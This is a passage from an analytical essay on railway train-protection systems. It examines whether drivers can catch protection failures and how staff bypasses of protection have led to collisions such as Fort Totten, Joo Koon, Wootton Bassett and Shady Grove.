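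The regulator can decide case by case whether trains may run during a PTC outage. On 5 December 2025, the passenger operator Brightline and the Florida East Coast Railway lost PTC when their central servers failed. Both asked for permission to run without it, and the regulator agreed the same day. FRA's *Brightline Trains Florida's and Florida East Coast Railway's Requests to Operate* (2025) records that the permission came with speed limits and other restrictions and ended at 11:59 pm on 8 December.

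An outside body approved this bypass, a limit stayed in force, and the permission had a fixed end date. But the regulator decided too quickly to wait for all the public comments. It normally invites them before it decides and has 45 days to do so. This time the comment period ran until 19 December, 11 days after the permission had expired.

### Limits that its defenders admit

The protection layer guards only against the hazards that its designers listed. US law requires PTC to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, entry into work zones without permission, and movement through points in the wrong position. FRA (2022) explains that on a line with signals, PTC has to enforce only restricted speed, not a full stop, when the points ahead are wrongly set or their position is unknown. The list does not include fallen trees or people on the track, so a train can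 hit either while obeying every limit that PTC enforces.

Designers can extend the protection layer to more hazards, but each one needs a sensor and a rule for responding, and cameras that recognise people are far harder to prove reliable than a speed calculation. Putting such a system inside the layer would lose some of the simplicity that justified giving the layer so much authority. Otherwise, a person or system that is less thoroughly proven has to deal with the hazard.

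ATP also depends on accurate information. In 2009, a track circuit near Fort Totten failed to detect a standing train, so the equipment treated the occupied track as clear.

The layer also cannot rescue anyone, although ETCS has some features that help. It can warn a driver not to stop in an unsuitable area and show where stopping would be safer. In areas the railway has designated in advance, it can also let the driver reverse a train out of danger, and it supervises the movement against a maximum speed and distance. Under ERA's rules, the driver starts that movement. ETCS has no information about which exit is clear or whether passengers have already climbed down behind the train.

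## Can a person on board catch a failure of the protection layer?

If a track circuit registers an occupied block as empty, the speed display in the cab looks the same as it would on a clear line. The driver's only sign of the fault may be the sight of the train ahead. A driver who sees it early enough can prevent a collision, as two drivers on Washington's Metrorail did within minutes of each other in 2005. In 2009, near Fort Totten on the same network, a driver pressed the emergency brake too late and nine people died.

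### Fort Totten, 22 June 2009

The fault began during maintenance, according to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010). On the night of 16–17 June, a crew replaced a part that feeds a track circuit's signal into the rails. The circuit covered a 738-foot block of track about half a mile north of Fort Totten station. With the new part in place, the crew had to raise the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent before the block would register as empty. At the higher power, the transmitter also produced a stray signal that reached the receiver through the metal equipment racks. This signal resembled the real one closely enough that the block could register as empty with a train standing in it.

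The crew could see that something was wrong because the circuit kept switching between "occupied" and "empty" when no train was there. They watched two trains pass and noticed no detection problem, although recorded data show that the circuit missed the first train. They then reported the switching and went off duty. Maintenance staff opened a work order, but nobody acted on it. Other technicians tested the circuit that day by connecting the rails near one end, where detection still worked. Investigators later repeated the test in the middle of the block, and the circuit failed it.

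Over the next five days the circuit failed to detect almost every train. On the usual timetable, about 1,080 inbound trains would have passed between the Wednesday and the Sunday alone. An undetected train normally came to no harm. The equipment sends speed commands only to trains it detects, so the train's permitted speed dropped to zero and it coasted into the next block, where it received commands again.

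This was the best chance for people on board to catch the fault, since they had days rather than seconds to notice it. Yet investigators found no record of any driver reporting a loss of speed commands there. Drivers also see a brief zero on the display when they get too close to the train in front, so they had little reason to suspect the equipment.

On the Monday afternoon, train 214 entered the block at about 25 mph, behind another train. Its driver was operating it manually because he did not trust the automatic train operation (ATO) to stop at the right place at platforms. This broke a rule requiring automatic driving in the rush hour. Managers had also required automatic driving before the fatal Shady Grove collision of 1996. At 25 mph the train could not coast out of the block, so it stopped entirely inside, and the circuit no longer detected it. A train under ATO could have entered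 just as slowly in congestion, and the circuit would have missed it too.

Train 112 was following under ATO. At 4:56:41 pm its speed command fell from 55 mph to zero, because the equipment could still detect train 214. Train 112 stopped, and its driver told passengers that there was a train ahead and they would be moving shortly. At 4:57:20 the 55 mph command returned and the train set off. The collision cut power to the third rail 48 seconds later.

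The equipment was still sending the 55 mph command at the moment of impact. Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed and skid marks on the rails, and they calculated from the damage that train 112 was travelling at 49 mph when it hit. The crash crushed about 63 feet of the train's 75-foot front car, killed the driver and eight passengers, and sent 52 people to hospital.

### How much time the driver had

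The track curved to the right, and a fence beside it blocked part of the view. In July 2009 the NTSB placed a similar train where train 214 had stood and approached it with another. The back of the standing train came partly into view at about 1,180 feet, but all of it, including both red lights, was not visible until 470 feet.

Investigators also calculated that if the driver had applied the emergency brakes the instant the whole of the other train came into view, train 112 would still have hit it at about 24 mph. If the driver had braked three seconds later, the impact speed would have been about 44 mph.

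These figures allow a rough estimate of how long the driver had. At 55 mph, a train covers 80.7 feet per second. The 24 mph result implies that train 112 needed about 580 feet to stop from that speed:

time to act = (sight distance − stopping distance) ÷ speed

from the partial view: (1,180 − 580) ÷ 80.7 ≈ 7.4 seconds

from the full view: (470 − 580) ÷ 80.7 ≈ −1.4 seconds

The result is negative, so by the time the driver could see the whole of the other train, it was too late to avoid hitting it. She would have had to brake within about seven seconds of first seeing part of it, or slightly longer if her own train had not yet reached 55 mph.

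Seven seconds was enough time to press a button, but she first had to realise that she needed to. Four tracks ran side by side there, two of them owned by a freight railway, so she had to work out which track the other train was on. She also had to recognise that it was standing still and that ATO was not about to brake. The equipment had stopped her train behind another less than a minute earlier, and it had probably done so many times before. The NTSB cites research showing that people who supervise highly reliable automation are likely to miss its failures.

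The NTSB concluded that the driver did not have enough time to stop once train 214 was in full view. That conclusion does not settle whether an exceptionally alert driver could have stopped after seeing only part of the train. Such a driver would have had to brake after just a glimpse, overriding equipment that had worked on every previous trip.

Late braking can still save lives because a train's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. An impact at 24 mph involves about a quarter of the energy of one at 49 mph.

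### Eight thousand alarms a week

Controllers had more information than the driver. Their software raised an alarm when a track circuit's readings did not match the movement of trains, and the faulty circuit would have set off such alarms repeatedly over the five days.

But the software produced about 5,000 alarms a week for blocks that seemed to be wrongly registering as occupied, and another 3,000 for blocks that seemed to be wrongly registering as empty. That averages one alarm every 76 seconds. Metrorail classed them as minor, so if nobody responded within 60 seconds, the software acknowledged and deleted them. It also created and deleted more than 1,000 "ghost" trains a week, which appeared on controllers' screens but did not exist.

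The NTSB concluded that this volume would have thoroughly desensitised controllers and that nobody could have expected them to foresee the collision. Their screens were also not designed to warn of an imminent crash.

About 100 of the network's 3,000 or so track circuits caused most of the alarms. Repairing those circuits would have made the remaining alarms far easier to take seriously. Spending one minute on each alarm would have taken 133 hours a week, which is too much for a controller running a line but feasible for a small maintenance team.

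### The two drivers who stopped in time

On 7 June 2005, a controller sent a train the wrong way at Rosslyn station, and trains backed up in the tunnel behind it. One of them stopped in a 900-foot block whose track circuit failed to detect it, so the next train kept receiving speed commands. That train's driver, who was supervising ATO, saw the train ahead and realised that his own was not slowing. He pressed the button that stops automatic driving, and his train stopped about 50 feet short of the one ahead.

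He reported a problem with speed commands to the control centre. When the line moved again, his train advanced into the same block and also went undetected. The driver behind him, who was also supervising ATO, saw that his own train was approaching too fast and applied the emergency brake. He stopped about 20 feet short, a distance a train covers in less than half a second at 30 mph.

These near-collisions are good evidence that people supervising automation can catch a failure of protection. They also show that catching one may not protect the next train, since the report of the first near-collision did not prevent the second. About an hour and a half later, an engineer dealing with another fault overheard a conversation about the emergency braking and asked for the data. Engineers then found the cause of the near-collisions and immediately barred trains from entering the section while another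 was in it. Old records showed that the circuit had been intermittently failing to detect trains since at least 1988.

The drivers had given Metrorail the information it needed to prevent the later accident at Fort Totten. Engineers issued a bulletin telling technicians to test circuits in the middle as well as at the end. They also wrote software that searched past data for blocks that had registered as empty too soon after a train entered the next one. They recommended running it monthly, but a manager later found no record that anyone had. None of the technicians interviewed after the accident knew about the improved test. The NTSB named the failure to adopt the improved test across the network as part of the accident's probable cause.

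After Fort Totten, Metrorail ordered drivers to run all trains manually until it could be sure of the train control system. Manual driving may keep people more alert, but a driver in manual mode would have seen the same 55 mph on the display and had the same view round the curve.

### Joo Koon, 15 November 2017

At Joo Koon in Singapore, the driver could see the train ahead the whole time. According to the transport authority's account, reported by the Malaysian news agency Bernama (2017), a train stopped at the station at about 8:18 am to let its passengers off because of a signalling problem. A minute later, another train stopped 10.7 metres behind it, as the protection system required. At 8:20, the front train closed its doors, but before it could leave, the train behind moved forward and hit it.

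The line was running two signalling systems, with communications-based train control (CBTC) on a new extension and older equipment on the rest. Singapore officials called a CBTC train's moving protected zone its bubble. A faulty signalling circuit had removed the front train's bubble, according to Stomp's *Joo Koon train collision*, and the system then treated the six-car train as having three cars, so it calculated that the train behind had room to move.

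Singapore's transport minister told parliament that the supplier, Thales, had not anticipated the sequence of failures that removed the bubble (Khaw, 2018, *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*). Neither the drivers nor the control centre knew that this could happen. If they had known, the driver of the following train could have switched to a restricted manual mode, or used the emergency stop button to keep the train still. According to the train's logs, the driver could not apply the emergency brake in time.

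The distances show why. If a train accelerates from rest by one metre per second every second, it covers 10.7 metres in:

time = √(2 × 10.7 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.6 seconds

The train would be moving at about 17 km/h by then, close to the reported impact speed of 16 km/h. The driver had less than 4.6 seconds to react, because the train also needed room to stop. Even if the brakes worked instantly and slowed the train as quickly as it had accelerated, the driver had to apply them within about 3.3 seconds of the train moving off.

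As at Fort Totten, the movement looked normal. The train in front had just closed its doors and was about to leave, so a driver waiting behind it would expect to move soon. Knowing that the protection could fail would have helped the driver more than faster reactions, because the driver would have had a reason to hold the train before it moved. The Singapore magazine Torque reported from the minister's answer that one protective bubble had already collapsed. The control centre allowed automatic running to continue because it did not expect the other bubble to fail.

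The collision injured 37 people, including four staff, according to *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2018). The transport authority, LTA, found that the train operator's actions had not caused the collision. Thales corrected the software and agreed to set up a simulator in Singapore for further testing. The authorities also separated the extension from the rest of the line until both used the new system. These remedies all addressed the protection system rather than how quickly drivers respond.

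### Experiments and task analysis

Lo and colleagues also report a task analysis of how a driver's work changes when a line moves from GoA1 to GoA2. Researchers observed drivers and other staff on manually driven passenger trains on Sweden's Iron Ore Line. They listed the drivers' tasks, then used published research to predict how ATO would change each one.

Under ATO, drivers would make fewer decisions but would have to intervene when something rare and dangerous happened. Long periods of monitoring could make them bored and tired, and they could lose driving skill with less practice. They might trust the automation too much and take over late, or be unsure whether it was in control. The analysis recommends displays that make the automation's state clear and warnings that combine sound, light and vibration.

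Such warnings help when the equipment has detected its own fault. At Fort Totten and Joo Koon it had not done so, so nothing could trigger a warning. The analysis also predicts risks but does not measure how often drivers would miss a failure. Lo and colleagues say the results still need to be checked by experts or through field observations, and may not apply outside Sweden.

The same project ran a simulation in the Netherlands with seven train drivers, who averaged 19 years' experience, and 19 traffic and network controllers. Each team worked through delays and disruptions with ordinary trains, then repeated them with trains under ATO. Drivers rated their workload at about 3 on a seven-point scale in both conditions. Three to six drivers rated each scenario, so the study could have detected only a large difference.

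The simulation could not show whether drivers would catch a failure, because the team could not simulate incidents with its ATO equipment. Technical problems also interrupted some runs, so the researchers did not analyse how well people performed their tasks. Participants' average trust in automation fell slightly over the day, from 3.5 to 3.2 out of 5. The NTSB was instead concerned about trust growing over months of faultless service, which a one-day simulation cannot reproduce.

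Some of the drivers suggested that the display show when ATO would start braking. At Fort Totten, the driver could learn that ATO was not going to brake only by waiting. If such a display had shown no planned braking, she might have recognised the danger as soon as she saw a stationary train on her track, though the curve would still have limited how early she could see it.

Spring, McIntosh and colleagues (2009), in *Level of automation*, tested vigilance more directly. They trained 40 students to drive a simulated intercity train at various levels of automation and measured their vigilance as a distance along the track. Distance is a good measure because it shows whether a train could still have stopped. But students in a simple simulator have not spent years watching reliable equipment, so their results do not give a detection rate for working drivers.

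### How much a human backstop adds

Let *f* be the rate of protection failures that would cause a collision if nobody intervened, and *p* the share that a person on board catches in time. That person may also cause accidents that would not otherwise happen, for instance by taking over and driving across wrongly set points. Call the rate of those *h*:

accident rate = *f* × (1 − *p*) + *h*

If *h* is zero, the benefit depends only on *p*:

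| Share of failures caught | Collisions left from 100 failures | Reduction in the accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |

Each safety integrity level allows a tenth of the failure rate of the level below, so a driver would have to catch 90 per cent of failures to provide the same reduction as one extra level.

The value of a driver also depends on how often protection fails. Suppose a line runs 100 trains for 20 hours a day, or 730,000 train-hours a year. If its protection fails dangerously once in a billion train-hours, drivers on every train who catch half the failures would prevent about one collision every 2,700 years. Any accidents that drivers cause could easily outweigh that benefit. If worn equipment or poor maintenance instead produces a dangerous failure every ten years, the same drivers would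 prevent a collision every 20 years.

Metrorail's record between 2005 and 2009 was much closer to the second case. The protection at Joo Koon failed while the line was switching signalling systems. A person on board is therefore most useful on lines with ageing or badly maintained equipment, and while a new system is being introduced.

The share of failures that drivers catch depends on how much warning they get. A driver might need four seconds to notice a stationary train, decide that something is wrong and brake. At 55 mph, with the stopping distance from Fort Totten, a clear view of 1,500 feet leaves 11.4 seconds before the brakes must go on, which is enough. If a curve cuts the view to 600 feet, it leaves a quarter of a second.

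Halving the speed makes a great difference, because it cuts the stopping distance to a quarter, or 145 feet:

(600 − 145) ÷ 40.3 ≈ 11.3 seconds

A railway that suspects a fault can therefore make its drivers far more effective by slowing its trains. For the same reason, drivers are much better at preventing accidents in degraded mode, when staff know protection is missing and run trains slowly, than when protection fails unnoticed at full speed.

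Over a whole line, *p* is an average of easy and hard cases. Nobody has measured the real percentages, so the ones in this example are invented. If half the failures gave ample warning and drivers caught 80 per cent of those, but only 5 per cent of the rest, they would catch 42.5 per cent overall. Drivers caught two of the four failures at Rosslyn, Fort Totten and Joo Koon. Even if those four were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent. They are not a random sample, because collisions always become known and near-collisions often do not.

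### The evidence that would settle the question

A railway would first need to count its protection failures, including those that nobody noticed. The software written after Rosslyn showed that this can be done with recorded track-circuit data. Inspections can also find faults before they cause a failure. In late 2009, technicians tested 1,482 Metrorail circuits and found 82 with the type of stray signal that had caused the Fort Totten collision. The signal was strong enough to need correction in eight of them.

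For each failure with another train approaching, the railway would then record how far ahead the driver could see, how fast the train was going, and when the driver braked. It would also need to determine whether the train would have stopped without the driver. Pooling these records across many railways would show how often drivers catch failures with a given amount of warning, provided that drivers could report near-collisions without fear of punishment.

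Experiments could produce results sooner, but the failure would have to surprise the driver. Drivers who have met one simulated failure will be looking for another, so each driver can provide only one realistic result. If the true catch rate is around 50 per cent, a study would need about 100 drivers to estimate it to within ten percentage points. They should be working drivers who have supervised faultless automation long enough to get used to it.

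Researchers have better data on how far away drivers notice an obstacle, which is a simpler question. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) provides 711 public measurements of drivers' reaction times and their distance from the obstacle. The measurements cover different speeds, train protection systems, and obstacle sizes and contrasts. In a simulator experiment with 43 train drivers, obstacle size, contrast and speed all significantly affected reaction times.

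The drivers in that experiment were driving the train themselves and had been told to react to objects on the track. A driver who has spent hours watching ATO work without a fault will probably respond later, so the results are best treated as an upper limit on how well a supervising driver would perform. The results also give railways a standard for testing cameras that could detect objects on a train with nobody at the front.

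## What happens when staff can switch protection off?

Railways let staff bypass protection mainly so they can move a train whose equipment has failed. Staff had permission in some of the accidents and near misses that follow and did not ask for it in others, so requiring permission is not enough by itself.

### 96th Street, New York

On the afternoon of 4 January 2024, a passenger pulled the emergency brake cords in several cars of a ten-car subway train at 79th Street station. The crew could not release the brakes. The control centre sent a supervisor and a car inspector, who could not release them either because one of the cord valves was leaking air. At their request, the control centre let them cut out the brakes and motors on the front half of the train. Staff could isolate the cars only in sets of five, so they had to disable half the train's brakes because of one leaking valve.

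According to the NTSB's *New York City Transit Train Collision* (2025), the empty train then set off for a depot. The only working controls were in the sixth car, where the supervisor drove without a view of the track. The original driver stood at the front as a "flagger" and described the line ahead over a handheld radio. Cutting the train in two had also disconnected the buzzer, the intercom and the loudspeakers between the halves.

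Near 96th Street the flagger saw a yellow signal and told the supervisor to slow down, but nobody answered. He then tried the buzzer, the intercom, the loudspeakers and another radio channel. The train passed a red signal 28 seconds after the yellow one. The train-stop arm beside the track had risen, but it had no effect because the brakes on the front cars had been disabled. The train hit the fifth car of a passenger train that was crossing onto its track. The collision caused 24 minor injuries and about $13 million of damage.

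New York's rules for this kind of movement required the driver to hear and answer the flagger continuously, and required both to stop the train if they lost contact. But the rules did not define how long a silence counted as lost contact, and the flagger had no quick way to stop the train. The supervisor said he braked when he noticed the silence, about 300 feet after the flagger had noticed it. A train moving at 10 mph covers that distance in about 20 seconds. The NTSB suggests that a fixed countdown in car lengths would have revealed the loss of contact sooner, because the supervisor would have noticed that the next number didn't come.

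Another rule required the train to stay below 10 mph, with a qualified person in the front half to apply the handbrakes or restore the brakes that had been cut out. Nobody received that job, although the conductor was standing there. Investigators concluded that neither action would have stopped the train in time anyway. Nor could they establish its speed, because it had no recorder. Their timings do allow a rough estimate. The train travelled 207 feet past the red signal, and the train it hit had come to rest within 13 seconds:

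average speed ≥ 207 ÷ 13 ≈ 15.9 feet per second ≈ 11 mph

If those times are accurate, the train was slightly over its limit, and no equipment was enforcing that limit.

The control centre had therefore agreed to the bypass although nobody had established that the radio could replace the train stop. The crew had to test their radios before moving, but a test on a stationary train does not show how well the radios work once it is moving. Investigators later sent 25 messages between the same two positions on a moving train, and only five arrived clearly and completely.

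The signalling also let another train cross in front of the damaged train, which would have been safe if the red signal could still have stopped the damaged one. Since June 2024, New York's control centre has had to keep other trains out of the same stretch of track and authorise the movement one stretch at a time.

### Washington: moving off without asking

On 28 March 2025, a Metrorail train stopped short of Washington's Union Station, although nothing on it had failed. The train was running early, and a controller working alone could not reach the driver by radio. According to the WMSC's *Improper Vehicle Movement* (2026), the controller cancelled a signal ahead, which reduced the train's permitted speed to zero. The controller later said this was not standard practice.

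The train stopped at 1:47:57 pm. Eleven seconds later the driver switched from automatic to manual mode, then selected "stop and proceed", which releases the brakes when a train is receiving no speed commands. The train was moving again 16 seconds after it stopped, and it ran 666 feet before the commands returned.

One Metrorail rule forbids changing mode on the main line without permission, and another forbids moving without speed commands unless a controller has approved it and given the train a clear block. The driver knew both rules. It was the last trip of the shift, the radio was busy, and the driver admitted being impatient and not checking for a train ahead.

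To use stop and proceed, a driver enters a numerical code after getting permission. This driver could enter the code without permission, so the equipment was not checking whether permission had been given. If the controller had to issue a new code each time, even an impatient driver would have to call the controller first, but a radio failure would then leave the train stuck.

Earlier that week, another driver had left the yard at Shady Grove and called the terminal supervisor twice for permission to continue, but the supervisor was not yet on duty. The driver had never taken a train out of that yard before, did not know to call the control centre instead, and moved towards an occupied platform without speed commands. A rule that requires a second person's permission also has to cover what to do when that person does not answer.

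Drivers also used automatic mode during the ban that followed Fort Totten, because the controls still worked. The WMSC's *Automatic Train Control Violations* (2024) describes a driver who switched on automatic mode in March 2023 out of curiosity and to rest their hands. The train overran a station by one and a half cars. Controllers did not notice the symbol on their screens that showed which mode the train was in. A year later, another driver ran an empty train through seven stations in automatic mode. Metrorail found out only because a technician was looking through data about something else, and then discovered four earlier occasions.

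### Wootton Bassett: one valve, two systems

On British trains, the Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounds a horn in the cab before a caution signal or certain speed restrictions, and applies the brakes if the driver does not acknowledge the horn. A separate system, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast, if the signal has the equipment.

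On 7 March 2015 a steam locomotive called Tangmere was hauling a charter train towards Wootton Bassett Junction in Wiltshire. The driver had his head out of the window because steam and smoke were obscuring the windscreen. He took 4.1 seconds to acknowledge a warning about a speed restriction, longer than the 2.7 seconds allowed, so the brakes came on.

The rules required the driver to stop and call the signaller, but he knew that a steam train takes time to get moving again and that stopping would probably delay other trains. The fireman, believing the driver had told him to, opened an isolating valve that released the brakes. RAIB's *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016), the official accident report, found that this distracted the driver just as the train passed a yellow signal, which he missed.

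The valve had also disconnected TPWS from the brakes, and neither man fully understood that. Before the red signal, TPWS correctly detected that the train was doing 53 mph where the limit it enforced was 45, and it triggered a brake command, but the brakes did not respond. The train stopped about 550 metres past the signal, across the junction. An express had gone through 44 seconds before the steam train passed the signal. RAIB calculated that with TPWS working, the train would still have overrun by about 420 metres but would have stopped clear of the express's track.

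The crew wanted to cancel one brake application, but the bypass disabled all automatic braking for the rest of the approach. Bypassing the brakes was also a habit, as crews had done it on two of the only three other days with usable recordings from the main line. The driver had answered questions about the correct procedure accurately in his last rules test, so more training would probably not have changed much. The warning horn was barely louder than the noise in the cab, so crews often missed warnings, and each missed warning risked a delay.

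The valve was supposed to carry a seal, but most of the crew members investigators asked had never seen one on it. Nobody recorded the seals' numbers, so a broken seal could not be traced to a particular day. The recorder channel that monitored the valve had not worked for at least ten months. The rail regulator, ORR, prosecuted the operator, West Coast Railways, and found that it lacked the procedures, training and monitoring to stop intentional misuse (ORR, 2016). West Coast Railways now logs the seal numbers and compares them from one examination to the next. Staff must report the removal of any seal to the company's control office at once.

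Seven months after Wootton Bassett, a fireman at the same company bypassed the protection system in a different way. TPWS had stopped a locomotive near Doncaster, and the driver was on the radio to the signaller, as the rules required, with his back to the controls. The fireman switched the protection unit off and on again, which cleared the brake demand, and set the train moving. He told the company that he wanted to save time. A standard in force since that June required new and upgraded units to keep the brakes on after a loss of power, but this locomotive had an older unit.

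### Reset and continue

British railways call it "reset and continue" when a driver clears an automatic stop and drives on without speaking to the signaller. A case at Purley, south of London, shows the danger. On 18 August 2006 the driver of an empty freight train passed a red signal because he thought the green signal for the neighbouring track was his. TPWS stopped the train 35 metres past the red signal. He reset the system by removing and reinserting a control key, and was moving again in less than a minute. The freight train then forced its way through points that the signaller had set for a passenger train, whose driver had already seen the danger and braked.

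The signaller could not call the freight driver directly because the locomotive lacked the right radio. He turned the next available signal red, and the train stopped there, 1,650 yards beyond the signal it had passed.

RAIB's *Signal T172 passed at danger at Purley station, Surrey* (2007) attributes the reset partly to confusion. The driver did not understand TPWS well, and a few minutes earlier he had used a button to override the train stop while leaving the yard. That override had a timer that expired before he reached the red signal, so TPWS was able to stop him, but the reset had no comparable protection.

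Drivers could also misread the reason for a stop. The original cab panel made it hard to tell whether the brakes had come on because of a missed AWS warning or because the train had passed a red signal. A driver who assumed it was a missed warning might see little harm in continuing. In simulator tests for RSSB's *Development and evaluation of improvements to the TPWS*, a prototype control unit raised the share of brake applications that drivers diagnosed correctly from 65 to 92 per cent.

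The resulting design has separate lights for a passed red signal, excessive speed and a missed AWS warning. *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015), by the Train Protection Strategy Group, an industry body, required the three lights on new trains that run on lines with TPWS. It only asked operators to assess whether older trains should have them. A later unit from the signalling company Thales adds spoken announcements.

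These changes help a driver who has misunderstood why the train stopped, but not with someone who understands and is in a hurry, like the fireman near Doncaster. To stop such a person, the equipment would have to hold the brakes on until the signaller released them, which the lights do not do.

### Kelana Jaya: driving by hand on a driverless line

Without a bypass, one failed sensor can stop a train and hold up every train behind it. Suppose a line has one track in each direction and a train every four minutes. If the sensor stops one train for 48 minutes, the time between the brake cords being pulled and the collision in New York, a dozen trains will queue behind it, some of them in tunnels. The NTSB accepts that crews in New York may sometimes need to drive a disabled train from a car other than the first.

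Staff who have no prepared way to move a train will have to improvise one. Staff on Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line faced something close to this on 24 May 2021. Each train on the line has two onboard computers and normally runs without a driver. When one computer failed on a train at 6:26 pm, staff emptied the train and sent it towards the depot under automatic control. The second computer failed at 8:13 pm, leaving the train stranded in a tunnel, where the control centre could no longer command it. Controllers told an employee to drive the train by hand to the nearest suitable station, where they could reset it.

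The driver took the train in the wrong direction. The transport minister said this was because the driver had too little information about which section of track he was on, according to the Selangor Journal. The driver should have been reporting the section numbers to the control centre, but he did not, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Critical SOPs were ignored in LRT crash* (2021).

Controllers had protected the stranded train by reserving its route, which held a second train, carrying 213 passengers, at KLCC station. They then released the second train without accurate confirmation that the stranded one was back under automatic control, and the two collided head-on. Free Malaysia Today's *Probe on train collision completed, AGC to decide next step, says Wee* (2022) reports 47 serious and 166 minor injuries.

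The investigating committee made 23 recommendations (Malay Mail, 2021). Its chairman said staff should have had a checklist, because the two computers seldom both fail and everyone needs to know what to do when that happens. The public account of the findings comes from a press conference and does not explain why the controllers believed the line was clear. A former ministry officer called the same day for the full report to be made public (Malaysiakini, *Make full LRT accident report public, urges ex-MOT officer*, 2021).

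Banning bypass would not have prevented this collision, because nobody chose to switch the computers off. Broken trains have to be moved, which is a good reason to design the procedure in advance and practise it. The equipment could have kept the reservation in place until the stranded train's computers were communicating again. This would have restricted the release of the healthy train without stopping anyone from rescuing the broken one.

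### How the safeguards compare

The table compares four of these bypasses as they stood at the time.

| Bypass | Second person's consent | Speed cap | Expiry | Record | Visible to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, front brakes cut out | Given by the control centre | Below 10 mph, by rule only | None | No recorder on the train | Control centre |
| Washington, stop and proceed | Required by rule, not by the equipment | 14 mph, enforced by equipment in 2009 | In effect, when speed commands return | Detailed log | Controllers, on screen |
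| Tangmere's isolating valve | Required by rule, not by the equipment | None | None | Channel for the valve broken | People in the cab |
| Train-stop override at Purley | None built in | None built in | Automatic, by timer | Data recorder | People in the cab |

Consent from a second person has the weakest record. In New York the person asked said yes, at Shady Grove nobody was there to ask, and at Union Station and Wootton Bassett the crews did not ask. Consent is a stronger safeguard if the equipment requires it and if the second person knows something the first does not, such as where the other trains are.

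A speed cap makes any collision less severe, even when everyone's judgement has failed. But the equipment has to enforce the cap, and someone still has to watch the track.

At Purley, the timer restored TPWS in time to catch the driver's mistake, but Tangmere's valve stayed open until the fireman closed it after the train had stopped. However, a timer cannot stop someone who is willing to bypass the system again.

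Logs prevent misuse only if people read them. After Wootton Bassett, West Coast Railways undertook to analyse at least one recording per driver each year. If a driver bypassed protection on one working day in ten, checking one random day a year would have a 10 per cent chance of finding out. Checking one a month would raise that to about 72 per cent:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

Software that flagged every bypass would be better still.

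Showing the bypass to a controller helps if the controller notices and can act. At Union Station the controller saw the train move but didn't radio the driver about it until three minutes later, and the driver stayed in charge of the train for nearly an hour. Keeping other trains away for as long as the bypass lasts, as New York now does, is more useful because it protects passengers even if the radio fails or the driver misjudges the distance. On this evidence, a railway that could adopt only two safeguards should probably choose a clear track around the train and a speed cap that the equipment enforces.

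### The data that would test this

To rank these designs fairly, a railway would have to record every bypass, including those that ended safely. Each record would have to include the bypass's reason, length, speed and approval, and whether another train was nearby.

The railway should also count how often the disabled system would have intervened. This is possible, since Tangmere's recorder captured the TPWS brake demand that had no effect. If one design produced ten such demands per thousand bypasses and another produced one, the railway could learn from the difference long before anyone was hurt. It would need to compare similar journeys, because staff may use one kind of bypass mainly in yards and another on busy lines.

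Britain could test the three-light panel by comparing how often drivers reset and continue on trains with and without it. If the true rates were 1 per cent of TPWS stops with the panel and 5 per cent without it, a study would need about 280 stops in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. British trains passed 291 signals at danger in 2014, and TPWS did not intervene every time, so collecting the data would take at least two years.

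Improvements to the industry's incident database in 2010 made TPWS events easier to report. But the risk model the Train Protection Strategy Group used in 2015 had a single figure, 2 per cent, for the chance that TPWS fails when needed. That figure combined equipment faults, some cases of drivers resetting TPWS and continuing, and other driver errors such as wrongly isolating the system. These problems have different remedies, so a railway would need a separate figure for each to learn which safeguard was working.

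Washington's Metrorail could run a simpler test. After the two incidents in March 2025, it gave the drivers refresher training and ran a video campaign about moving without speed commands. Its trains already log every change of mode. Comparing those logs with the control centre's recorded permissions, before and after the campaign, would show whether unauthorised movements became less common. If they did not, the case for a code that only a controller can issue would be stronger.

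## Can a control centre see enough and act in time?

On the night of 6 January 1996, a Metrorail controller in Washington learned by radio that a train was running unusually fast on slippery track. He had more than a minute to order the driver to stop. But managers had told controllers to leave trains in automatic mode, so he let it continue. The train slid through Shady Grove station and hit another train, killing the driver.

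### Shady Grove: responsibility without authority

For most of Metrorail's first 20 years, its drivers drove manually in bad weather and entered stations at no more than 25 mph. Managers ended that practice because of damaged wheels, according to the NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996). Wheels that lock and slide along the rail develop flat spots, and Metrorail recorded 77 such incidents in four days of November 1995. One group of engineers blamed manual driving. Their director wanted more tests before drawing a conclusion, but on 17 November the control centre's superintendent told controllers to allow manual driving only in an emergency.

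Nobody monitored the effects of the ban. Metrorail counted 82 flat wheels in the six weeks before it and 92 in the six weeks after. Trains overran platforms 14 times in the first 17 days of November and 49 times in the remaining 13. Other causes may have contributed, but managers did not investigate, partly because they saw overruns as an inconvenience to passengers rather than a danger.

Snow reached the line on the evening of 6 January, and trains began sliding past platforms. One of them was T-111, a four-car train heading for the terminus at Shady Grove.

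| Time (pm) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:27:35 | The driver reports overrunning Twinbrook station by all four cars |
| 10:31:55 | The driver reports overrunning Rockville by one car; the controller tells him to open the doors on the other three |
| 10:35:30 | The driver reports a permitted speed of 75 mph; the controller tells him to stay in automatic mode |
| 10:36:40 | The driver reports that the train has reached 75 mph; the controller acknowledges this 12 seconds later |
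| 10:37:05 | The controller asks whether the speed has dropped; the driver answers "35/35" |
| 10:40:15 | A supervisor at Shady Grove reports the collision |

The train hit an empty spare train about 470 feet beyond the platform, at 22 to 29 mph. Its two passengers were unhurt. Both controllers knew that staff often left the spare train on the arrival track, although managers had given spoken instructions to keep it on the other track.

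#### The system that had been setting the safe speed

Automatic train supervision (ATS) normally held trains to 59 mph between Rockville and Shady Grove. Trains received this limit at the Rockville platform. Because the front car of T-111 had stopped beyond the platform, the train left without receiving the limit, and ATS defaulted to its highest setting. The only remaining limit was the 75 mph set by automatic train protection (ATP).

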